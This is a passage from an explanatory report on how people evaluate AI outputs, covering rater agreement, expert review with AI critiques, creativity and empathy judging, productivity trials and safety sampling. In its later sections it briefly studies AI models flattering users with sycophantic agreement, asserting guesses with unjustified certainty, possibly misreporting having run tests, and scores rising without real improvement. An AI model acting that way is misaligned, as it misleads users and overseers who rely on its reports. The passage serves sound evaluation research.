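Recordings of the discussions show why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. Discussion can fix both. In 23% they made different predictions, for example about how widely a technique would work, and in 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. More time would not settle a disagreement about priorities, and many of the predictions can't be checked without doing the research.

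*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026) gives clinicians a checklist for grading health advice on ten qualities, including accuracy, safety, completeness and recognition of uncertainty. The clinician first imagines the answer an expert would give. For each quality, the clinician then starts at the lowest of four grades and moves up only if the answer being graded has none of the faults that rule out the next grade. The most serious fault therefore determines the grade, so correct statements about a drug can't make up for a dangerous dose.

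Fifteen clinicians tried the rubric on 250 outputs in four settings, including answers to patients' questions and letters between doctors. Depending on the setting, pairs of clinicians chose the same grade 31% to 53% of the time. They agreed on whether the output was good or bad on a given point 59% to 80% of the time. AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered grades, ranged from 0.49 to 0.80. Like AC1, it can be high simply because most outputs get good grades, and many outputs in this study did. For example, on answers to patients' questions, more than 90% of the ratings for Gemini 2.5 Pro were positive on nine of the ten points.

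The clinicians were also investigators on the study, so other clinicians might agree less. Only three of the 15 felt very confident about imagining the expert's answer, and eight felt somewhat confident. The pilot contained no planted errors, so it can't show how many dangerous answers the clinicians approved.

Giving raters a written reference may work better than having them imagine one. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) gave five experts 30 answers from AstraZeneca's chemistry assistant, along with notes on what each answer should include. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for relevance, clarity and whether the assistant had kept to its role. One expert marked a single answer as falling short on keeping to the role, while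 another marked 13. The notes covered completeness, but the rubric evidently didn't make the assistant's role clear.

### Running an expert evaluation

Experts should know the specific task as well as the field. A cardiologist may be a poor judge of advice about a rare skin disease, and someone who writes Python every day may not know the library that a program uses. A short test on real outputs with known faults is a better way to check this than a CV. Recruiting takes longer than many evaluators expect. *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care* describes sending 1,111 invitations to Brazilian health professionals to evaluate instructions without pay. 134 people agreed to take part, and 72 of them never completed an evaluation.

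Evaluators should use a pilot to set the time limit. Suppose experts find 30% of planted faults in 20 minutes, 60% in an hour and 65% in two hours. An hour is then a sensible limit, whereas scores given after 20 minutes would mostly reflect how convincing the work looks. The 109 minutes in GDPval was for judging an expert's first result on a task. Further results should take less time because the expert already knows the files, so one expert should judge every model's result on a task. Experts also need an "I could not check this" option, so that evaluators can tell which scores are based on a real check.

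Written reasons should say where the fault is and what harm it would do. A colleague can verify "Line 40 drops the last customer, so the total is too low" but not "the analysis lacks rigour". OpenAI grouped the GDPval experts' reasons and found that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost mostly because they didn't follow instructions, whereas GPT-5 lost mostly on formatting. Reasons for approval are just as important. An expert who approves a program should list the inputs they tried, so readers can see what they didn't try.

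Planted faults show how much the experts miss. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a careful way to make them. A programmer adds a subtle bug to an AI-written program and explains it as if reporting it in a review, then checks that an AI reviewer misses it in at least one of three attempts. These bugs tend to be more serious and harder to find than those reviewers have already caught in models' own code, so detection rates for planted bugs don't apply directly to natural ones. An evaluator could therefore also include outputs that earlier raters approved but that later proved wrong in use. Some of the planted faults should be omissions, such as a missing warning or control group.

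### AI-written critiques

A critique lists possible faults, each linked to a passage in the work. It can save an expert from searching the whole text, but the expert must then check which faults are real.

McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to critique code. They compared it with paid reviewers who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs planted in the code. The researchers think this was mainly because the reviewers made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the libraries the code used.

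In another test, reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Their critiques covered serious faults more fully than those of reviewers without help. They also contained more trivial complaints and invented bugs, though fewer than CriticGPT produced alone. McAleese and colleagues found that, in general, critiques that listed more faults were more likely to include both the real one and a false one.

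They also tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT's training data, which was mostly not code, using answers that a rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater read the answer with the critique and lowered its rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters without critiques did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference overstates how much critiques help people see faults, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some second raters may also have believed a false criticism.

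In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 55% of errors of four points on the rating scale, but only 29% of errors of two points. Experts might therefore accept more than half of an AI reviewer's false criticisms, although criticisms of code may be easier to test.

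Newer systems find more errors, but their false alarms need measuring too. In Litvak's test, the best single system found 71 of the 100 planted errors and the worst found 30, so combining several systems helps considerably. Combining them also gives the expert more criticisms to read, and Litvak did not count how many were false.

To measure both effects, an evaluator can have experts finish and lock their own reviews, then show half of them a critique and give the other half the same amount of extra time without one. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial of this kind, in which 50 students will review research with or without AI feedback. For example, suppose 20 of 100 programs have a serious fault. With extra time alone, experts find 10 of the faulty programs and wrongly reject 4 of the 80 sound ones. With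 critiques, they find 15 and wrongly reject 12. The critiques help experts catch five more faulty programs but also lead them to reject eight more sound ones. That is a good trade for software that controls a medical pump, but perhaps not for a website's colour picker.

The following budget is invented. It assumes 80 programs that would each take a programmer four hours to write and an hour to check, with two experts per program.

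| Procedure | Cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Experts matched to the task | 30 hours to test ten candidates | Specialists find no more planted faults than other programmers |
| One hour per check | 160 hours | Many checks run to the limit, and extra time raises detection |
| Written reasons | 13 hours, at 5 minutes each | The reasons name no line or input and would fit any program |
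| Ten extra programs with planted faults | 30 hours to prepare and check | Experts find nearly all of them, but users keep reporting serious bugs |
| AI critiques after a locked review | 40 hours, at 15 minutes each | Experts accept invented bugs, or scores for sound programs fall |

The total is 273 hours, compared with 320 to write all the programs by hand. If the evaluator has only half of those 273 hours, checking 40 programs properly is better than spending half as long on each of the 80. The smaller sample makes the results less precise, but the evaluator can calculate by how much. Rushed checks can make a model look better than it is, and the evaluator could not tell this from the scores.

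## Judging creativity, tone and overall quality

POLLUX raters agreed less about creativity and general impression than about most other criteria, although people can judge originality, tone and overall quality without looking anything up. Vague definitions and differing standards, both described earlier, probably explain some of the disagreement. Raters may also have read too little model writing to know what is typical of it.

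If nobody has defined creativity, one rater may call a story creative for its surprising plot, while another marks it down for its ordinary language. They might agree if asked about plot and language separately. In *CreativeInstruct* (2026), three annotators compared sets of five texts from two systems and chose the better set. They agreed less about diversity than about overall creativity. The researchers attribute this to annotators giving different weight to variety of wording, structure and meaning, all of which can count as diversity. Only 14 of the prompts were judged by all three, so the difference could also be due to chance.

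Raters who share a definition may still have different tastes. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) argues that disagreement among experts is a structural property of judging creative work, not noise. This is plausible, but careless raters disagree too. An evaluator would need to have raters score the same texts again, as described earlier, to tell taste from noise.

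Lack of exposure is easier to overlook, because inexperienced raters may agree perfectly well that a cliché is original.

### The POLLUX calibration exercise

Before the main rating, Martynov and colleagues had experts read 720 texts, the answers of 20 models to the same 36 prompts. One prompt asked for an advertisement for a hat with ears, aimed at women aged 30 to 40. The experts marked each answer green, yellow or red in a spreadsheet and added comments.

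Many of the answers seemed creative at first, but when the experts read them one after another, they found that nearly all the models used the same stock phrases and plots. For a tense conversation between lovers, for example, the models kept using "rain outside windows" and "whitened knuckles". The researchers had raters read a selection of such texts before the main evaluation so that they wouldn't mistake these patterns for creativity.

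Originality is thus a property of a text in relation to other texts, and a rater can't see it in one story alone. A simple way to express this is to measure how surprising an element is by

−log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of comparable texts that contain it. If 18 of 20 models put rain outside the window, the rain scores 0.15. An image that only one of the 20 uses scores 4.3. Someone who reads a single story has no way of knowing which kind of image it contains. Rarity isn't enough, of course, since a string of random words is also rare.

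The evaluator has to choose which texts to compare an answer with, such as the same model's other answers, other models' answers or published fiction. A parent who wants one bedtime story may not care that a thousand other families got nearly the same one, but a magazine editor who reads hundreds of submissions will. If repetition matters, the evaluator should show raters several answers by the same model together and ask them to note what recurs. The evaluator should also tell them in the instructions whether to look for repeated wording, plots or ideas.

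Martynov and colleagues didn't compare raters who had read the samples with raters who hadn't, so nobody knows how much reading them changed the scores. It might also have taught raters to recognise model writing and mark it down for its origin. To check this, an evaluator could give half the raters 40 model stories to read and the other half 40 human ones, then ask everyone to score the same mixture of both. If the first group marks down only the stories with common images, the exposure has worked as intended. If it marks down all the model stories, including those with fresh images, the raters have probably learned to recognise model writing.

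### Expert tests of creative writing

In the 1960s the psychologist Ellis Paul Torrance devised tests of creative thinking that scored people on fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. *Art or Artifice?* (2023) adapted them to judge finished stories. Eight writers and teachers of writing proposed 126 measures, which the researchers condensed into 14 yes-or-no questions. For example, experts judged whether the ending felt earned, the story avoided clichés and it had meaning below the surface.

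Ten other experts applied these tests to 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and 36 by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. The models wrote from one-sentence summaries of the magazine's plots and expanded their stories until they were roughly as long as the originals. Three experts judged each group of four stories with the same plot, without knowing who wrote them. Each expert answered the 14 questions with reasons and then ranked the four stories, which took more than two hours per group.

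The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, while the models' stories passed between 8.7% and 30.0%. These models are long out of date, so the agreement figures are now more useful. Experts' agreement on single tests, measured with a version of kappa for several raters, averaged 0.41. It was 0.27 for coherence and 0.66 for originality of theme, although originality might seem more subjective. Experts agreed better on the number of tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69. The researchers therefore recommend having one expert apply all 14 tests to a story.

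The gap between the magazine's stories and the models' probably explains much of the 0.69 correlation. On average, the magazine's stories passed 11.9 tests and the models' passed between 1.2 and 4.2, depending on the model. If experts agreed only on these averages, and their counts for individual stories varied independently around them with a standard deviation of about 2.7 tests, the counts would still correlate at 0.69. The result therefore doesn't show that experts can agree on which of two good stories is more creative, which is the harder question with current models.

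*Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (2024) questioned this comparison. It used shorter stories, included non-expert judges, and reached a more favourable view of the models. It attributes the difference partly to repeated expansion, which may have made the models' stories worse in the original comparison.

*CreativityPrism* (2025) reuses only the tests on which experts reached a kappa of at least 0.4. At most six of the 14 meet this threshold. They include all three originality tests, but the tests of coherence, pacing and character development are among those dropped. Dropping unreliable tests makes a score more repeatable but also changes what it measures, so a model's score could rise even if its character development got worse.

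### Experts and ordinary readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the preferences of 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes with those of 516 college-educated general readers. Each comparison paired a passage by a trained writer with one by a model, both up to 450 words long and imitating the same well-known author. The model passages came either from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with examples, or from a ChatGPT model further trained on the author's complete works.

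The table gives the results for writing quality. An odds ratio above 1 means that readers favoured the AI passages.

| Readers | AI passages | Odds ratio | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Prompted | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| General readers | Prompted | 1.82 | 0.08 |
| Trained writers | Further trained | 1.87 | 0.67 |
| General readers | Further trained | 5.42 | 0.12 |

With prompted models, the two groups had opposite preferences, so the choice of raters would have decided which side won. The general readers hardly agreed with each other about any given pair, but their average preference was clear, with a 95% interval from 1.53 to 2.15. Both can be true at once. If every reader picked the AI passage 60% of the time regardless of its content, two readers would agree on 52% of pairs, exactly the rate expected by chance, and kappa would be 0. The average over thousands of choices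 would still show a preference for AI. An average can therefore be meaningful when kappa is low, but it poorly predicts what any one reader will like.

Exposure may explain part of the difference between the groups. Trained writers were much less likely to choose prompted passages that detection software recognised as AI-written, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. General readers didn't penalise such passages. After the model was further trained on the author's books, the software rarely recognised its passages and the trained writers preferred them, so loyalty to human authors doesn't fully explain their earlier choices.

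Lay judges and experts also gave different reasons for their preferences. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), which seems to draw on the same expert judgements, reports that lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, while experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. When some of the experts learned that they had preferred AI passages, they began to question their criteria for good writing. Evaluators should therefore hide who wrote each text until the raters have finished.

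Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for such differences in five existing collections with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They modelled each reader's preferences from 17 measured features, such as sentence length and changes in sentiment. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, and the other, mostly experts, to themes, rhetorical variety and emotional development. But experts and non-experts had judged different collections on different rating scales, so the contrast may partly reflect the stories. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) also found that ratings of very short fiction varied with expertise and reading habits, and recommended using both experts and non-experts. It makes sense for evaluators who do this to report each group's ratings separately.

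### Judging empathy in parts

Tone raises similar problems. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts and a number of crowdworkers rate 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The ratings covered 21 questions from four questionnaires. The table shows weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts larger disagreements more heavily. The middle column gives the median for the three pairs of experts.

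| What raters judged | Between experts | Experts and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Exploring the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Shifting the focus to oneself | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Empathy, as one overall question | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Showing understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.14 |
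| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Communicating an understanding of feelings | 0.29 | 0.37 |

Experts agreed well on the parts of empathy that have visible signs, such as questions and advice. They agreed less on whether a reply validated or understood someone's feelings, which most people would consider more central to empathy. When one supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different," the experts called the reply dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone has. One of four crowdworkers agreed, while the other three thought it validated emotions, encouraged the person to say more or showed understanding.

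Kumar and colleagues say agreement on one questionnaire was low partly because it treated empathy as a single quality, but their figures only weakly support this. The questionnaire's average was low largely because experts disagreed about fluency, and its single question about empathy had higher agreement than several narrower questions in other questionnaires. The questionnaires covered different conversations, so the comparison is rough, but splitting a quality into narrower questions clearly doesn't guarantee better agreement.

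Splitting a quality into parts can also produce several names for the same thing. One questionnaire covers nine parts, including how much a reply would make someone feel understood, accepted, cared for and seen. For eight of the nine, an expert's other answers predicted more than 90% of the variation in the score, so the extra questions took time but added little information.

The people who had asked for support also rated the replies on this questionnaire. On six of the nine parts, crowdworkers' ratings were closer to theirs than experts' ratings were, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that crowdworkers and recipients may both have been generous, and crowdworkers did give higher average scores than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Even so, 0.11 is very low. Experts agreed fairly well with each other about feelings that the recipients reported quite differently.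 Recipients are the better judges of whether a reply makes them feel understood, while experts are better placed to judge whether it follows good professional practice.

### Choosing a protocol

Four protocols are common for these criteria, and they address different causes of disagreement.

| Protocol | Vague definition | Differing taste | Little exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Removes the need to define grades, but not the quality | Records preferences without explaining them | Helps little, since raters see two texts at a time |
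| Scale with an example for each grade | Helps most with what a grade means | Favours the taste of whoever chose the examples | Helps if the examples include typical model writing |
| Separate sub-criteria | Helps if the parts are clear | Shows where raters differ | Doesn't help |
| Independent ranking by experts | Leaves the definition to the experts | Shows how far experts share a taste | Helps, since repetition becomes visible |

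Examples for raters need careful selection. The POLLUX rating screen shows a sample answer for each grade, and for depth, the grade 2 sample is about twice as long as the grade 1 sample. Raters could easily infer that longer answers are deeper. Two or three examples per grade, of similar length and in different styles, would be safer.

Independent expert judgement has the longest history in research on creativity. In the Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982, experts work separately, without a shared definition of creativity, and rate works relative to each other. If their ratings still agree, their instructions can't explain the agreement, although similar training might.

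*RAVEL* (2026) used a related procedure. Its 36 writing experts each scored sets of nine texts written to the same instruction. Two experts scored each text, and their agreement was high for writing (kappa = 0.71). But no group scored the texts one at a time, so the study can't show that seeing them together helped. The five experts who agreed most with their colleagues then rechecked the scores. Selecting experts this way makes the data more consistent but favours the majority's taste.

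Ranking also reduces how much evaluators have to read. A ranking of *n* texts implies *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, so nine texts give 36. Showing each pair separately would mean presenting 72 texts, counting repeats. But the 36 comparisons aren't independent, and evaluators can't keep nine long stories clearly in mind. Four or five is probably a sensible limit for stories of 2,000 words.

*The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) used different pairs of texts for scoring and for comparison, so a reviewer's earlier score for a story couldn't influence the comparison. Evaluators who want both scores and comparisons can do the same.

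### Does splitting a quality destroy it?

Many writers and critics would object to scoring a story in parts. Chakrabarty and Dhillon quote a legal scholar who calls style "a holistic attribute", a combination of many choices. The POLLUX literature panel likewise wanted to judge form and content as a whole. On this view, whether a plain sentence is good depends on who is speaking and what has just happened.

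Suppose a reader gives 10 points to a story in which a child narrates in plain language, and 10 to one in which a pompous lawyer narrates in ornate language. Swapping the styles spoils both stories, and the reader gives each 2. No scheme that adds a score for the narrator to a score for the language can reproduce these judgements. Both pairs of stories contain the same two narrators and the same two styles, so the scheme must give them the same total, but the reader gives the first pair 20 and the second 4.

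Marco and colleagues found some evidence that features of a text interact in shaping readers' preferences. A method that allows for interactions predicted those preferences better than one that adds the features up. But the first method also allows for simpler patterns, such as a preference for sentences of medium length, so its better predictions don't prove that interactions matter much.

Splitting a quality into parts also shifts attention towards the parts raters can judge reliably. If a developer trained a model on the most reliably judged parts of empathy, the model might learn to ask many questions and never talk about itself, without getting any better at responding to what people feel. Its total score would rise, and agreement among raters would stay high.

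A sub-criterion can, however, cover a relationship between parts. An evaluator can ask whether the language suits the narrator, which covers the example of the child and the lawyer. Several of the 14 creativity tests work this way, such as the one on whether the plot's turns are both surprising and appropriate. But such questions bring back some of the original difficulty. Coherence, which concerns how all the elements of a story work together, tied for the lowest agreement of the 14.

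A better argument for splitting an overall verdict into separate ratings is that the verdict alone doesn't show a developer what to improve. If experts prefer one model's stories 60% of the time, the developer still doesn't know whether the other model needs better endings or fewer clichés. An overall verdict can also hide that one rater rewarded clarity and another rewarded risk-taking, and defenders of holistic judgement have to explain how anyone would notice this.

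Splitting a judgement into parts therefore seems useful for explaining it but risky as a replacement for it. Raters should rank or compare the whole texts first, before a list of parts changes how they read, and score the parts afterwards. The evaluator should publish the overall result separately instead of calculating it from the part scores.

The evaluator can also test how much the part scores leave out. Suppose experts score the parts of 60 stories and also say which stories they prefer overall, comparing them in pairs. The evaluator uses 40 of the stories to find the combination of part scores that best predicts the experts' preferences, including interactions between parts if there are enough data, and tests it on pairs from the other 20. If the part scores predict an expert's choice 60% of the time and a second expert's choice predicts it 75% of the time, the experts share a standard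 that the list of parts doesn't capture. Their written reasons for the pairs that the part scores got wrong may show what it is.

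## Judging usefulness, safety and honesty, which one answer does not show

Raters who score a single answer for usefulness, safety or honesty can record only an impression, because the answer doesn't contain all the evidence they need. Usefulness, as described earlier, often shows only after people act on an answer. A model may be unsafe because of one answer in 10,000, and raters can't tell that from the other 9,999. A true answer can still be dishonest if the model presented a guess as knowledge, or would have told someone with different opinions the opposite.

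### Felt and measured usefulness

Software development offers a good test of how far such impressions can be trusted. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a trial by the research organisation METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The effect of AI is

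*S* = (average time with AI) / (average time without AI) − 1,

so a negative value means that AI saved time.

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The measured figure comes from times the developers themselves reported for each task. They could apparently say how long a task took, but not how long it would have taken without AI. A rater scoring an answer for usefulness has the same problem, because usefulness depends on what the user would have done without the answer.

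The slowdown itself is out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on code they knew extremely well, and the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

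METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One wrote of avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. AI probably speeds up these developers now, but this study design can't measure by how much, and this problem gets worse as people rely more on the tools.

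The gap between felt and measured speed may outlast the slowdown, although a single trial with 16 people is weak evidence of the gap's size. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants, also found that results for perceived productivity were mostly positive, while objective measures gave more neutral and negative results.

The wording of the question also matters. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. The median answer was that AI made work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. One likely reason is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an interactive chart that is quick to produce but not important. Even the value figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates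 of any group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

### From a finished task to a result

Faster work on a task doesn't necessarily produce much more of what people want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, before the tools had spread so widely. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers saved 180% more sets of changes to their code, worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps during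 each app's first three months did not.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing code. Suppose writing code is 40% of the work on a release, and AI makes it three times as fast. The release then takes 0.6 + 0.4/3, or about 73%, of the original time, so a developer can publish 36% more releases. Even if writing code took no time, the gain would be only 67%.

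This study was not randomised, and developers may adopt AI just as they start a busy project. However, the researchers matched developers on earlier activity and found no sign of diverging trends before adoption. They could judge quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, so they may have missed improvements in some releases. Evaluators can reach very different conclusions about the same tool depending on whether they count changes, releases or users.

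In education, an answer that looks useful might do harm. A rater would probably give a high score to a clear solution to a homework problem, but a student who reads it may learn less than one who works the problem out. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment with 30 instructors and 2,379 students at the University of Maryland, in which some instructors' classes were given an AI tutor. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor, and recorded participation in online course activities was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, which was significant only at the 10% level.

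These results are hard to interpret. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever used the tutor, and about 40% of those had a single session. If users accounted for the whole drop of 0.29 standard deviations, they would have dropped by an average of 0.29/0.15, or 1.9 standard deviations, enough to take an average student to the bottom 3% of the class. The tutor's answers can hardly have caused so large a drop, so either its presence changed how other students and their instructors behaved, or the two groups of instructors differed from the start.

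With only 30 instructors, chance differences between them matter a great deal. If a tenth of the variation in grades came from the instructor, 2,379 students in classes of about 79 would provide only as much information as 270 students randomised individually. The trial also barely tested tutoring, because only two instructors ended the term with the tool in the mode that guides students towards an answer, and 0.7% of students' requests asked for feedback on their own work.

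*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports the opposite result from 55 science and technology classes with 7,200 students. Instructors designed their own AI tools, and exams taken without AI measured what students had learned. The two trials differ in too many ways to show which difference explains the opposite results, but how a class uses an AI tutor may well matter more than how good the tutor's individual answers look.

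### Outcome trials and follow-up ratings

An outcome trial gives a random half of the participants access to the model and compares what both halves achieve. Without randomisation, keen users can make a tool look more effective than it is. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes another of Liu's studies, in which pupils who regularly practised maths with an AI tutor scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The regular users may have scored higher because they were more motivated.

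The evaluator should choose the outcome before the trial starts and measure it the same way for everyone. For an AI tutor, the outcome could be students' scores on an exam taken without AI, and for a legal assistant, the number of contracts that a senior lawyer accepts without changes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several ways such trials can go wrong. People in the control group may use another AI system, colleagues may share what the model told them, and the developer may update the model halfway through. The evaluator should therefore keep the model version the same throughout, record who uses which tools, and randomise whole teams or classes if their members work together.

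These trials need many people. A common rule of thumb is that an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations requires 16/*d*² people per group, so an effect of 0.2 requires 400. Randomising whole classes requires more. Trials are also slow. Liu and colleagues tested a tutor based on GPT-4o in the autumn of 2025 and published the results a year later, when much better models were available. A trial also measures only the average effect of having the tool, not which answers helped. To learn that, evaluators can compare raters' scores for single answers with users' results, as described earlier.

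Follow-up ratings take fewer resources. The evaluator contacts users a week or a month after a conversation and asks what they did and what happened. Questions about events are more reliable than questions about worth, since the developers in METR's study still misjudged the effect of AI after finishing all their tasks. For example, "Did the landlord return your deposit?" is a better question than "How useful was the advice?"

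The answers still don't show what would have happened without the model, and many users won't reply. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users reply and 240 say the advice worked. That is 80% of the replies, but the share of all 1,000 users for whom it worked could be anywhere from 24% to 94%, depending on the 700 who didn't reply. People whose problem got worse may be especially unlikely to answer. Phoning a random 50 of those 700 would narrow the range more than sending the survey to another 1,000 people.

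### Safety and the rule of three

For safety, the difficulty is that serious failures are rare. Suppose raters read 300 answers and find none that is dangerous. If a model fails in a share *p* of its answers, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

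(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If evaluators find no failures in n randomly chosen answers, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A sample of 300 answers with no failures therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1%. A model that fails in 0.5% of its answers would pass the same test 22% of the time, and it would produce 5,000 failures a day if it gave a million answers.

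The rule also assumes that raters notice every failure. If they notice only a share *d* of them, the limit rises to 3/(*dn*). The table assumes five minutes of rating per answer.

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean answers needed | Rating time | Clean answers needed if raters miss half the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 25 hours | 600 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 250 hours | 6,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 2,500 hours | 60,000 |

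The answers must also be independent and come from a random sample of real use. Suppose an evaluator collects ten answers to each of 30 prompts, and answers to the same prompt tend to fail together. The sample then gives little more information than 30 independent answers would, and the limit is closer to 10% than to 1%.

A single failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. If the developer fixes that failure and runs the same prompts again, a clean result is weak evidence that the model has improved, because the fix was aimed at one of those prompts. The developer needs a fresh sample of prompts to support that claim.

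### Targeted probes

Random samples seldom contain dangerous situations, so evaluators also write prompts that create them. For *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) had clinicians and crisis counsellors write the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Each conversation has a list of what a good reply must do. Many safety tests check only whether a model refuses a dangerous request, but a person in a crisis needs help, and a refusal may discourage them from seeking it.

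The 25 models rarely wrote anything harmful. More often, they recognised the crisis but did not do enough about it. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it left out at least one step for connecting the person with help, such as naming a particular crisis service. Most of these conversations still offered some route to human help, but in 18% the final reply offered none. A rater who checked only for harmful replies would have approved nearly all of these conversations.

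Rein and colleagues also had testers hold 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with one small model that passes ordinary refusal tests. Eighteen contained at least one violation, most often flattering agreement with the user. Tests of single answers can therefore miss failures that build up over a conversation. Because the testers were trying to provoke violations, the 90% rate may not apply to long conversations in general.

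Evaluators need to know how common each situation is to turn probe results into a failure rate for ordinary use. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a crisis, and the model handles 20% of these badly. The rate of crisis failures is then 0.001 × 0.2, or one conversation in 5,000. A random sample of 300 conversations would contain no such failure 94% of the time, while 200 crisis probes would reveal about 40. With a million conversations a day, the model would give 200 people in a crisis a bad reply every day.

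Probes can find only the kinds of failure that someone thought to look for, so evaluators also need random samples and a way for users to report problems. People also disagree about what counts as a failure, and their views sometimes differ by group. Even the clinicians in *DistressBench* agreed only 75% of the time on whether a reply had recognised the crisis, partly because nobody had specified whether the reply had to name the person's distress explicitly.

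### What a model has grounds to say

Honesty is hard for raters to judge even when they have the facts. Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, interviewed 20 people who had rated short texts that models wrote from a given source. Nine found it difficult to tell whether a text was honest. Some said they would need to know the author's intent, which the text didn't show. The definition may have added to the difficulty, since the researchers had divided honesty into correctness, relevance, completeness and keeping to the source, and a text can fail on all four because its author made an honest mistake.

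A more workable definition is that an honest model asserts only what it has grounds to believe and doesn't hide its doubts. Under this definition, a model can be accurate without being honest, for example when it guesses the right year but sounds certain.

Evaluators can check some of this using evidence from outside the answer. If a model says that it ran a program's tests, the evaluator can look for the command in the log. If the question is factual, such as what year something happened, the evaluator can ask it ten times in new conversations. If the model gives four different years and sounds certain each time, its certainty was unjustified. The evaluator can also collect several hundred statements that the model called certain and count how many are true. None of these checks catches a model that gives everyone the same confident falsehood about something the evaluator can't verify.

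Honesty also requires that a model's assessment not depend on what the listener wants to hear. Models that flatter users or agree with them too much are called sycophantic, and user ratings are a particularly poor way to detect sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

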